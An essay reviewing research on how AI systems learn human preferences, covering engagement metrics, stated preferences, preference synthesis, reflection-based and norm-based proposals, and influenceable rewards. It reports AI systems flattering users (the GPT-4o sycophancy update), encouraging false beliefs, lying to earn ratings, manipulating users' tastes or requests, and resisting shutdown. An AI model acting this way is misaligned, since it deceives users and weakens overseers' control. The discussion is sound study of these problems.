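The experiment also suggests that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, whereas the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts her own behaviour correctly. Suppose instead that she thinks p is 0.8 when it is 0.95. She expects to look at 9 items and gain 6 units of value, but she looks at 24 and loses 9. Until she notices, she will keep coming back, and the platform will record high engagement even though it is harming her.

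### When people say what they want

These studies show that a system learns measurably different things from people's choices than from their endorsements. But none of the studies independently measured what participants really valued, so they can't show that the endorsed preference is the true one. Stated preferences also had their own problems.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the one Twitter's algorithm produced, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed, and about as much towards the other side.

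Nobody used this feed, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce in such a small pool. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced the hostility without showing readers more from their own side. But the researchers chose the aim of reducing hostility themselves rather than deriving it from the users' answers.

Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. Perhaps people are uneasy about favouring their own race but endorse favouring their own party. If so, asking people what they prefer will correct the racial bias but strengthen the partisan one.

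The wording of the question matters too. Someone asked whether she wants to see each tweet might say no to every one from the other party and still wish that she were more open-minded. The question gives her more time to think than a click does, but her answer is still a first-order preference. Khambatta and colleagues came closer to second-order preferences by asking what people would ideally want to read, but the answers don't show why they would want it.

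People may be unable to answer that question anyway. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) argues that replacing behaviour with stated preferences would not solve the problem, because people often know which option they like without knowing how they came to like it. It recommends combining stated preferences with behaviour and other signs of a person's state of mind, such as her searches and response times. Surveys also produce far less data than clicks, so a platform that relied on surveys would have to guess most of a user's preferences from a few answers.

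Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, raise the problem that asking about a preference can help create it. They cite experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favourably when they read how many patients survive it than when they read how many die, although the figures were equivalent. Similarly, asking someone about her "ideal" reading might lead her to think about the person she would like to appear to be. Her answer could be sincere and still depend heavily on the word "ideal". Choices also depend on how the options are presented, so this is a reason to distrust both kinds of evidence rather than go back to relying on clicks.

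### How ratings on the spot reward flattery

People often rate the advice that chat assistants give them about their own lives. Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she plans to leave her job and sell candles. She might give a thumbs-up if it calls her brave and a thumbs-down if it asks how she will pay her rent. She rates the answer within seconds, long before she could know which answer would have helped her more. If developers train the assistant on such ratings, it will learn to flatter people and agree with them, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy.

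This happened in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

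OpenAI did not publish its weights, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the candid answer about the candle business scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user ratings, while the flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If each signal has half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6. The flattering answer wins whenever the main signal's share is below 62.5%, even though the answers and the users' opinions of them stay the same.

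Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. The trial had relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which would all tend to miss a fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

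The episode is good evidence that users' approval can be a misleading guide, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI gave no figures, described its explanation as an early assessment, and noted that the assistant's memory of past conversations can also make sycophancy worse.

One remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) considers an assistant that advises shoppers. If a shopper wants a quiet dishwasher, the assistant can earn a high immediate rating by saying that a noisy one is quiet. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers simulate what happens after the purchase before asking a person or another language model for feedback. If the simulation is accurate, the assistant can no longer gain by raising false hopes. This corrects the shopper's beliefs about the dishwasher, but it doesn't show whether she approves of wanting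 one.

### Asking again later

Real conversations give some idea of how often users approve of help they might later regret. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

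They then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But the share was well below average when there were signs, often a statement of regret, that the user had actually acted against her values or made judgements that weren't her own. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and later wrote things like "it wasn't me", much as Frankfurt's unwilling addict disowns his craving.

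This comparison uses different conversations, so it doesn't track how one person's opinion changed. A user who has just complained to an assistant will naturally give it a thumbs-down, users who regret something may never come back to say so, and many people don't rate conversations. Still, users evidently didn't mind the risky conversations at the time, which is a problem for anyone who trains a model on their ratings.

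Instead of copying these ratings directly, developers often use a preference model, which is a reward function learned from people's comparisons. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to bring out harmful deference, such as requests to be told what to do, and generated 32 responses to each. Users seemed to like responses that encouraged such deference, but choosing the responses that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share that encouraged it.

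Few studies have asked the same people twice. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people used chatbots for two weeks and rated 71 conversations both immediately and later. Only trust ratings changed significantly. They fell (p = 0.045), but with so few people and several kinds of rating, this could easily be chance. In interviews, some participants said they had changed their ratings after seeing how the advice turned out, and others because a later conversation or a message from a colleague had made them think again.

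Larger trials suggest that first impressions are often a reasonable guide. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot were at first more willing to recommend the experience than a control group, by 0.86 standard deviations. Two weeks later they were still more willing, though the gap had shrunk to 0.32. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to change how people thought about a breakup. Asked whether they would recommend it, users gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 5.8 in the control group. Their distress was still lower a week later, so the session they liked also seems to have helped them.

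*Tailored to you* (2026) found that people did not regret what they had shared or decided significantly more or less with a chatbot personalised through a survey or through memory than with an ordinary one. The estimated increases in regret were small, at 0.13 and 0.08 standard deviations. Personalisation might have been expected to increase regret by making the chatbot more persuasive or leading people to reveal too much. Flattery and harmful deference may therefore be a more serious problem than immediate ratings in general.

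Regret won't reveal every case where an assistant has misled someone. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement and then acted on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users still believed the theories, and conversations with signs of such false beliefs received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Many of these users would probably still approve if asked again a month later. A machine could recognise their mistake only if it could identify the theories as false.

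Even when a person has her facts right, her judgement of a choice may depend on when someone asks her. Suppose a woman uses an assistant to write her brother an angry letter. She is pleased with it when she posts it, but regrets it the next week, when he stops answering her calls. A year later they are speaking honestly for the first time, and she is glad she sent it. The designers of a machine that learned from what she endorsed would still need a reason to favour one of these judgements over the others.

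## Proposals for what an AI system should learn

An assistant learning from the woman who sent her brother an angry letter would need a rule for turning her changing judgements of the letter into guidance. Researchers have proposed several, but they disagree about whether the result should be a utility function, how much a person's wishes about her own desires should count, and how to treat commitments she wouldn't describe as desires.

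### Building one function from many small preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for building a single utility function for each person, which he explains in an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He starts from partial preferences, which are judgements that someone makes within a small mental model of part of the world. For example, a woman deciding whether to invite a friend to the cinema pictures little more than the film, herself and the friend, and thinks the evening would be better with the friend there. Armstrong counts such judgements as her real preferences, even when she says or does something different. This is one of the assumptions he needs, because his theorem with Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants.

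The machine then has to combine the pieces. Armstrong's earlier post, *Resolving human values completely and adequately*, shows one way of doing so, using a man who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Each statement v that he might agree with has a weight w(v), from 0 to 100, for how strongly he holds it. It also has an endorsement θ(v, R), from −1 to 1, of each reward R, such as eating bacon or being slim. The weight of R in his final function is a sum over all the statements:

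weight of R = Σ w(v) × θ(v, R)

Suppose a man holds "I want to keep slim" with a strength of 60 and "I'm not worried about my weight" with a strength of 80, and the first endorses slimness at 1 while the second endorses it at −1. The total is 60 × 1 + 80 × (−1) = −20, so a machine would try to make him fat. But not worrying about his weight doesn't mean he wants to be fat. Armstrong therefore changes the formula so that a statement like the second one can cancel a reward but can't turn it into a penalty.

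Statements can also express second-order preferences by endorsing or rejecting other statements. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the machine in the 2019 version sorts partial preferences by level and processes them from the highest level down, updating its method after each level. A weak preference about one's desires need not override a strong desire, because it only adjusts that desire's weight.

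Suppose a smoker's craving gives smoking a score of 4 and her concern for her health gives abstaining a score of 3. She also holds two views about her desires, "halve my cravings" and "weigh all my desires equally". The second view restores every desire to its full strength.

| What the machine applies | Smoking | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither view | 4 | 3 | Smoke |
| "Halve my cravings" only | 2 | 3 | Abstain |
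| "Halve", then "weigh equally" | 4 | 3 | Smoke |
| "Weigh equally", then "halve" | 2 | 3 | Abstain |

The last two rows describe the same woman with the same views. Sorting her views by level helps only if one is clearly higher than the other. If "weigh all my desires equally" is a general instruction for combining desires, the machine applies it first and the halving afterwards. If it is a judgment about wishes like "halve my cravings", it cancels the halving. She may never have thought about which she meant.

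A reader of Armstrong's earlier post suggested adding ever higher levels of preferences and taking the result the process converges to, but noted that it might never converge. For example, a person might wish she craved cigarettes less, wish she were less strict with herself, wish she took that strictness more seriously, and so on. The answer would then depend on whether the machine stopped at an odd or an even level.

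Commitments also enter the function as preferences, but the machine doesn't always treat them like other preferences. Armstrong separates preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, from preferences about one's identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true. By default, the machine adds up preferences about the world but combines preferences about identity so that none is sacrificed too much. Suppose a worker wants to be both a good provider and a loyal workmate. Working through a strike scores 9 for the first and 1 for the second, while striking and taking a weekend job scores 4 for each. Adding the scores favours working, by 10 to 8. Comparing only the lowest score for each option favours striking, by 4 to 1. The second rule is closer to how people treat loyalties they wouldn't give up for money, but the machine would apply it only if it had classified the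 worker's loyalty as part of his identity.

*Some Comments* objects that people are unreliable about how a machine should combine their preferences, and often say things that would be disastrous for a machine to act on. For example, a smoker could easily agree to "Weigh all my desires equally", which sounds fair, without noticing that it strengthens her cravings. *Some Comments* also compares the agenda to early work on image recognition, in which researchers designed features by hand but large models with few hand-designed parts later did better.

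Armstrong replies that he wants an adequate function, not an elegant or perfect one. The procedure has a default for people without strong views about their own preferences, and precautions to ensure that it reaches an answer. He also expects people's strongest general preferences, such as that nobody should kill everyone, to steer the result away from disasters. This is some reassurance about disasters, but it doesn't help with the smoker, since neither of her possible results is one.

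Armstrong thinks gaps in people's preferences are a harder problem than contradictions. The bacon-lover may have no opinion about liposuction. He might oppose it if he first heard that lazy people use it to cheat, and accept it if he first heard that efficient people use it to save time. Armstrong's earlier post proposes that the machine average the opinions the bacon-lover might form without undue influence from the machine. If he would oppose liposuction with a weight of 60 in half of those futures and not mind it in the other half, his utility function would give opposing it a weight of 30, which doesn't match his view in either half.

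The concepts in a preference can also stop fitting the world. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes Armstrong's later work on this problem, which he calls model splintering. When physicists gave up the ether, they had to extend results that had relied on it into a new framework, and preferences can need the same treatment. In a discussion of *Some Comments*, one participant points out that a person who wants to be "healthy" and a person who wants to keep her organs as they are may make the same choices today. If it became possible to replace organs with better machines, perhaps only the first would agree to it. A utility function that fits both people's choices now could be badly wrong about one of them later.

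*Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) proposes building a complex value from simpler ones. If designers reward a machine for the sight of smiles, it may fill the world with pictures of smiles. Petersen would also reward it for laughter, unprompted reports of happiness, the absence of coercion and certain brain scans, and would constrain how these trade off. No single trick would satisfy all of them, so the machine might have to look for the one thing that usually causes them.

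Petersen illustrates the blending with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. These scores are imaginary:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

With weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, Harvard wins by 6.7 to 6.1. With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, Columbia wins by 6.9 to 6.1. Harvard is 2 points better on both research and comfort and 5 points worse on culture, so it wins only if culture gets less than two sevenths of the weight. In the actual decision, Raiffa and his wife scored ten objectives, then behaved for a week as though they had accepted the result, to see how well they slept.

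Petersen would have the machine look for the most coherent fit among its values and beliefs, any of which may be revised to fit the others. The smoker's wish would therefore have no special priority, and her other concerns might or might not override her craving. The machine could likewise include a worker's conviction that strike-breaking is wrong as a basic aversion, which broader principles might later override.

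Petersen calls the main difficulty the recipe problem. Nobody knows which simple values, in what mixture, would produce the right complex one. Unlike a cook who can taste the soup and try again, people might not get a second attempt with a machine far more capable than they are. Petersen accepts that a vague goal is dangerous but thinks a simple and precise one would be worse, because it would certainly differ from what people value.

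### What people would want after reflection

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. In the simplest case, a person lacks only knowledge. For example, Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. An assistant that knew this would give him box B.

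Being "more the people they wished they were" brings in second-order preferences. The smoker wishes she did not crave cigarettes, so the machine would consult a version of her without the craving. Commitments count if they survive the process. The machine should serve the worker's loyalty to his workmates if he would still stand by them after thinking it all through, but not if he would conclude that a clever speaker had talked him into it. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity as a whole, and he wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree.

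Even one person may reach different conclusions on reflection. The smoker could resolve her conflict by giving up cigarettes or by giving up her wish to quit, and she might be content either way. Her choice could depend on whether she first talked to a friend with lung disease or to a cheerful 90-year-old smoker. More time and knowledge might only make her more confident in whichever answer she happened to reach.

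Armstrong also worries that reflection tends to simplify people's values. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he points out that someone with very few preferences, or none, can easily make them consistent. If reflection led many different people to the same values, this might only mean that it had discarded most of what they cared about. In a 2013 post, he imagined a version of himself who keeps widening his altruism, from people to animals, then to all living things, then to everything that exists. Each version approves of the next step, but the last is so upset by the damage that living things do to one another and to rocks that he decides to destroy all life.

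A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal can treat disagreement between end points as a finding. Suppose a machine simulated the smoker's reflection a hundred times, and she ended as a contented non-smoker in seventy of them and a contented smoker in thirty. If she wanted honest information about the risks in all hundred, the machine should give it to her. It shouldn't treat the majority outcome as her real answer, because a different choice of starting conversations might have reduced the seventy to forty. This restriction seems sensible, but it would leave the machine without guidance on the question she most wanted settled.

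Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction. If someone's preferences change only because she learns more or reasons better, a machine can aim at the preferences she would have with more information. But people also change by drifting, by deciding to become different, or by adapting to a bad situation. Taking up religion or getting used to an oppressive marriage involves more than becoming better informed, so the machine can't assume that it should serve the person's later preferences.

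### Norms for the job

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should aim to meet the standards that suit its role rather than to satisfy preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should do what a good assistant would do. They think that training on human ratings already works this way, whatever developers call it. Raters usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. A rater might laugh at a cruel joke and still mark it as harmful. The ratings are evidence of a standard, and they need not match any rater's utility function.

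On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, and doesn't apply her preferences from one setting to another without good reason. It recognises that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it allows her values to change in acceptable ways. It also respects people other than its user. If the smoker had told such an assistant she was trying to quit and later asked it to order cigarettes, it might mention her plan and then do as she decided. Her second-order preference would affect how the assistant helped her, but the assistant wouldn't calculate its weight against her craving.

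This approach also suits commitments better than a utility function does. The airline passenger who lowered his window shade accepted a limit on how he pursued his own comfort. An assistant that refuses to help its user harass an ex-husband accepts a similar limit on how it pursues the user's goals, and its designers don't have to pretend that the user secretly wanted it to refuse. An assistant that understood the worker's loyalty would not treat the strike as a financial mistake.

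But someone still has to settle the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate them. They offer several replies to the worry that people won't agree. When a system affects almost nobody but its user, different people can have systems that follow different norms. When it affects others, people have a strong reason to agree at least on minimum standards. Designers could also use norms that people would agree to if they bargained fairly. Agreeing on norms should also be easier than agreeing on one scale that compares everyone's preferences.

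The last reply is persuasive, since people with very different aims in life manage to share a road. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because imagined bargaining, like imagined reflection, may have several outcomes. Majority voting isn't neutral either. If most raters are insensitive to a certain kind of insult, a system that learns from them will produce it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers might give more weight to the people whom the insults target, or let copyright holders veto copying that most users would enjoy. These may be good rules, but whoever adopts them is making a moral choice that doesn't come from the ratings.

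An assistant that follows norms must still learn each user's preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept. The norms only govern what it does with those preferences.

### What two developers have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should consider several things when it helps someone, including what the person immediately wants, the deeper goal behind the request, standards the person would expect without stating them, the person's right to make their own decisions, and their long-term wellbeing. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but need not fix them.

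The constitution treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may have no wish to learn programming and be happy, on reflection, to keep relying on Claude for it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills might not be. Anthropic also wants people to return to Claude because it does them good, as a friend does, and not because they feel compelled to.

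OpenAI's Model Spec, in versions published through 2025, puts more weight on who may give the model instructions and what those instructions are meant to achieve. It protects users' longer-term interests largely through specific prohibitions. The model must not steer users towards its own aims, flatter them, or encourage them to rely on it emotionally at the expense of their relationships with other people. A user who asks for praise of a weak business plan should get honest criticism, whether or not he would endorse hearing it.

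The two approaches probably recommend the same answer to most requests. They could differ over a man who has thought carefully about his life and would endorse having a chatbot as his only companion. His reflective endorsement is a reason to go along with him, though Anthropic's concern for his wellbeing is a reason not to. OpenAI's rule about emotional reliance weighs more directly against going along with him. A specific rule is easier to apply and check, while a test of endorsement allows for people who are sure what they want. But an assistant almost never sees anyone's full reflection, so it has to guess the result from a few messages. Both documents state what the companies intend, which isn't evidence that the models behave that way.

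### Asking for reasons

Another way to learn what people value is to ask them why they would want one answer over another. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried this with 500 Americans in "What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?" (2024). A chatbot interviewed each participant about how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. If the participant offered a slogan like "support her choice", it tried to find out what they would pay attention to in that situation, and why. One person might look for signs that the girl was speaking from her own convictions, and another for someone in her life who could help her. The participant then approved a short written summary of the value.

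Participants next read stories about someone who had moved from acting on one value to acting on another in the same situation, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined the answers into a "moral graph", in which arrows run from each value to those that people thought wiser. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well. A similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't been judged the wisest.

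The question about wisdom asks people to compare ways of choosing, much as Sen's meta-ranking does. It avoids some of the trouble with "halve my cravings", because each comparison concerns a particular situation and comes with a reason that others can examine. The question may be less suited to commitments. If a worker says "I strike because we voted to", an interviewer looking for something more personal might treat this as a slogan and keep asking. The worker could end up approving a sentence about the warmth of solidarity when he meant that the vote bound him to strike.

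A language model conducted the interviews and wrote the summaries, so it may have supplied some of the values it was meant to find. Participants could correct a summary before approving it, and a written reason is easier to dispute than a number in a reward function, but people often accept a flattering description of themselves. The 89% figures measure whether participants were satisfied with the process, not whether it described them correctly.

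Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Lowe and colleagues developed the idea in "Full-Stack Alignment" (2025), which calls for "thick" models of value. A thick model would have enough structure to separate a lasting value from a passing preference, and to represent how one person's choices depend on other people's. Edelman and colleagues think that utility functions have too little structure for this, and that plain text, such as a list of principles, leaves too much open to interpretation. The objection is that someone has to choose the structure, and whoever decides what counts as lasting has already taken a position on the smoker, whose craving may have lasted longer than her wish to lose it.

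Zhi-Xuan and colleagues sketched one such structure in 2024. In their model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, then weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They also point out that a standard reward function, which adds up a score for each moment, does not easily represent promises. On the morning of the strike, the gate, the pickets and the weather are the same whether or not the worker gave his word. Unless the designers include the promise in the machine's description of that morning, the reward for what he does at the gate cannot depend on it. A utility function over whole histories can include the promise, but it then has the same weakness as unlimited redescription.

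### Leaving some choices open

A person who weighs her values against one another may still be unable to rank some of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A machine could represent this incomplete ranking by keeping a separate score for each value, or a range of acceptable weights, and asking her to choose whenever these don't determine which option is better.

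Suppose Raiffa regarded both sets of weights in the earlier example as reasonable. Harvard would win on one and Columbia on the other, so the machine would leave the choice to him. If Columbia then offered a pay rise worth one point of comfort, Harvard would still win on the first set, by 6.7 to 6.4, and Columbia on the second, by 7.2 to 6.1, so he would still have to decide for himself. Had he been exactly indifferent before the rise, any improvement would have settled the choice in Columbia's favour.

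The same method could represent the smoker without taking a side in her conflict. The machine could keep one ranking with her craving at full strength and another with it halved. Refilling her asthma prescription would come out ahead in both rankings, so the machine could do it. The two would rank cigarettes differently, so it would ask her. It could likewise score a worker's loyalty and his wages separately, and convert between them only if he supplied a rate.

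One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It might trade the Columbia job with the rise for the Harvard job, since it ranks neither above the other, and then trade Harvard for Columbia without the rise, which is worse than what it started with by every set of weights. Armstrong similarly argues for a utility function on the grounds that agents without one lose value and come under pressure to acquire one. But an agent can avoid this particular loss by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. It doesn't need a complete ranking to follow that rule, so the argument for building a utility function is weaker than it looks.

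The practical objections are harder to answer. If the range of acceptable weights is wide, the machine will return too many options to be much help, and if it is narrow, the designers have already made most of the hard decisions. The timing of questions matters too. The smoker might say yes to cigarettes on Friday night and no on Saturday morning, so a machine that chose when to ask could determine the answer. It would be better to let her decide in advance when the machine should consult her, though some decisions can't wait until then.

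### When the system changes what it is learning

A machine that talks to someone every day can change her values. The proposals so far consider only how a machine might find those values or help her work them out. In a 2024 paper on changing and influenceable reward functions, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed that standard methods, which assume that preferences stay fixed, can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want.

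Suppose a woman watches videos for a year. At present, a month of documentaries is worth 6 to her and a month of clips of people quarrelling is worth 3. But after a month of watching the clips, she would value them at 9 and the documentaries at 2.

| Whose tastes count | Documentaries all year | Quarrels all year |
|---|---|---|
| The tastes she has at the time | 72 | 102 |
| The tastes she has now | 72 | 36 |
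| The tastes she would end up with | 72 | 108 |

A system that adds up her satisfaction month by month will show her the quarrels, and so will one that aims to please the person she becomes. A system that judges by her present tastes protects her from them, but it would also rule out a poetry course that she would find dull at first and love by the end. So would a system that requires a choice to suit both her present and her future tastes. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious.

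Shortening the period over which the system plans can help. A system that plans only one month ahead will show documentaries, because 6 is more than 3. Over two months, the plans tie at 12, and changing her tastes scores higher only over three months or more. But a system that never plans more than two months ahead can't help her plan a degree, and it could still change her tastes by accident.

A system could decide which changes to help with by using David George's test, which is to find out what tastes a person prefers to have. The woman may want to come to love poetry but not quarrels, although both changes are a loss by her present tastes. But a year of angry clips might also change which tastes she prefers to have, by persuading her that good citizens ought to be angry. The system could rely only on what she said before it influenced her, but then it would ignore her if she later changed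 her mind for good reasons. Even the first conversation may have influenced her, since asking about a preference can help to create it, as Kanwal and Tran warned.

People's requests can change, just as their tastes can. Suppose an assistant scores 9 for completing an easy request and 5 for a hard one, and training leads it to maximise its total score over many requests. It then has a reason to persuade its user to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would remove that reason by leaving gaps in the assistant's preferences. It would rank the ways of carrying out any one series of requests, but it would not rank one series against another, so it would gain nothing by changing what its user asked for. They took the idea from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who has since developed it in "Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency" (2025). Thornley's agents have preferences between outcomes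 in which they run for the same length of time, but not between outcomes in which they run for different lengths of time, so that they have no reason to resist being switched off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such gaps into large systems.

A machine that is uncertain about its goal could also deceive itself. Petersen calls this danger "thinkful wishing", adjusting what one wants to match what one can easily get, like the fox who decides that the grapes are sour. If the assistant has some freedom to interpret what its user values, it may come to favour whichever interpretation is easiest to satisfy, without changing the user at all. It might conclude that she mainly wants reassurance, for example, because reassurance is easy to provide.

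No assistant can avoid influencing people. If the smoker asks whether she should try to quit, encouraging her, discouraging her and changing the subject may each affect what she wants next month. Designers therefore need a view about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Anthropic's constitution offers one test: if Claude is influencing a person in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. The test would catch an assistant that frightened the smoker with invented statistics, but not a video service that openly told the woman it was showing her quarrels because she watched them to the end, even though her tastes might change just as much.
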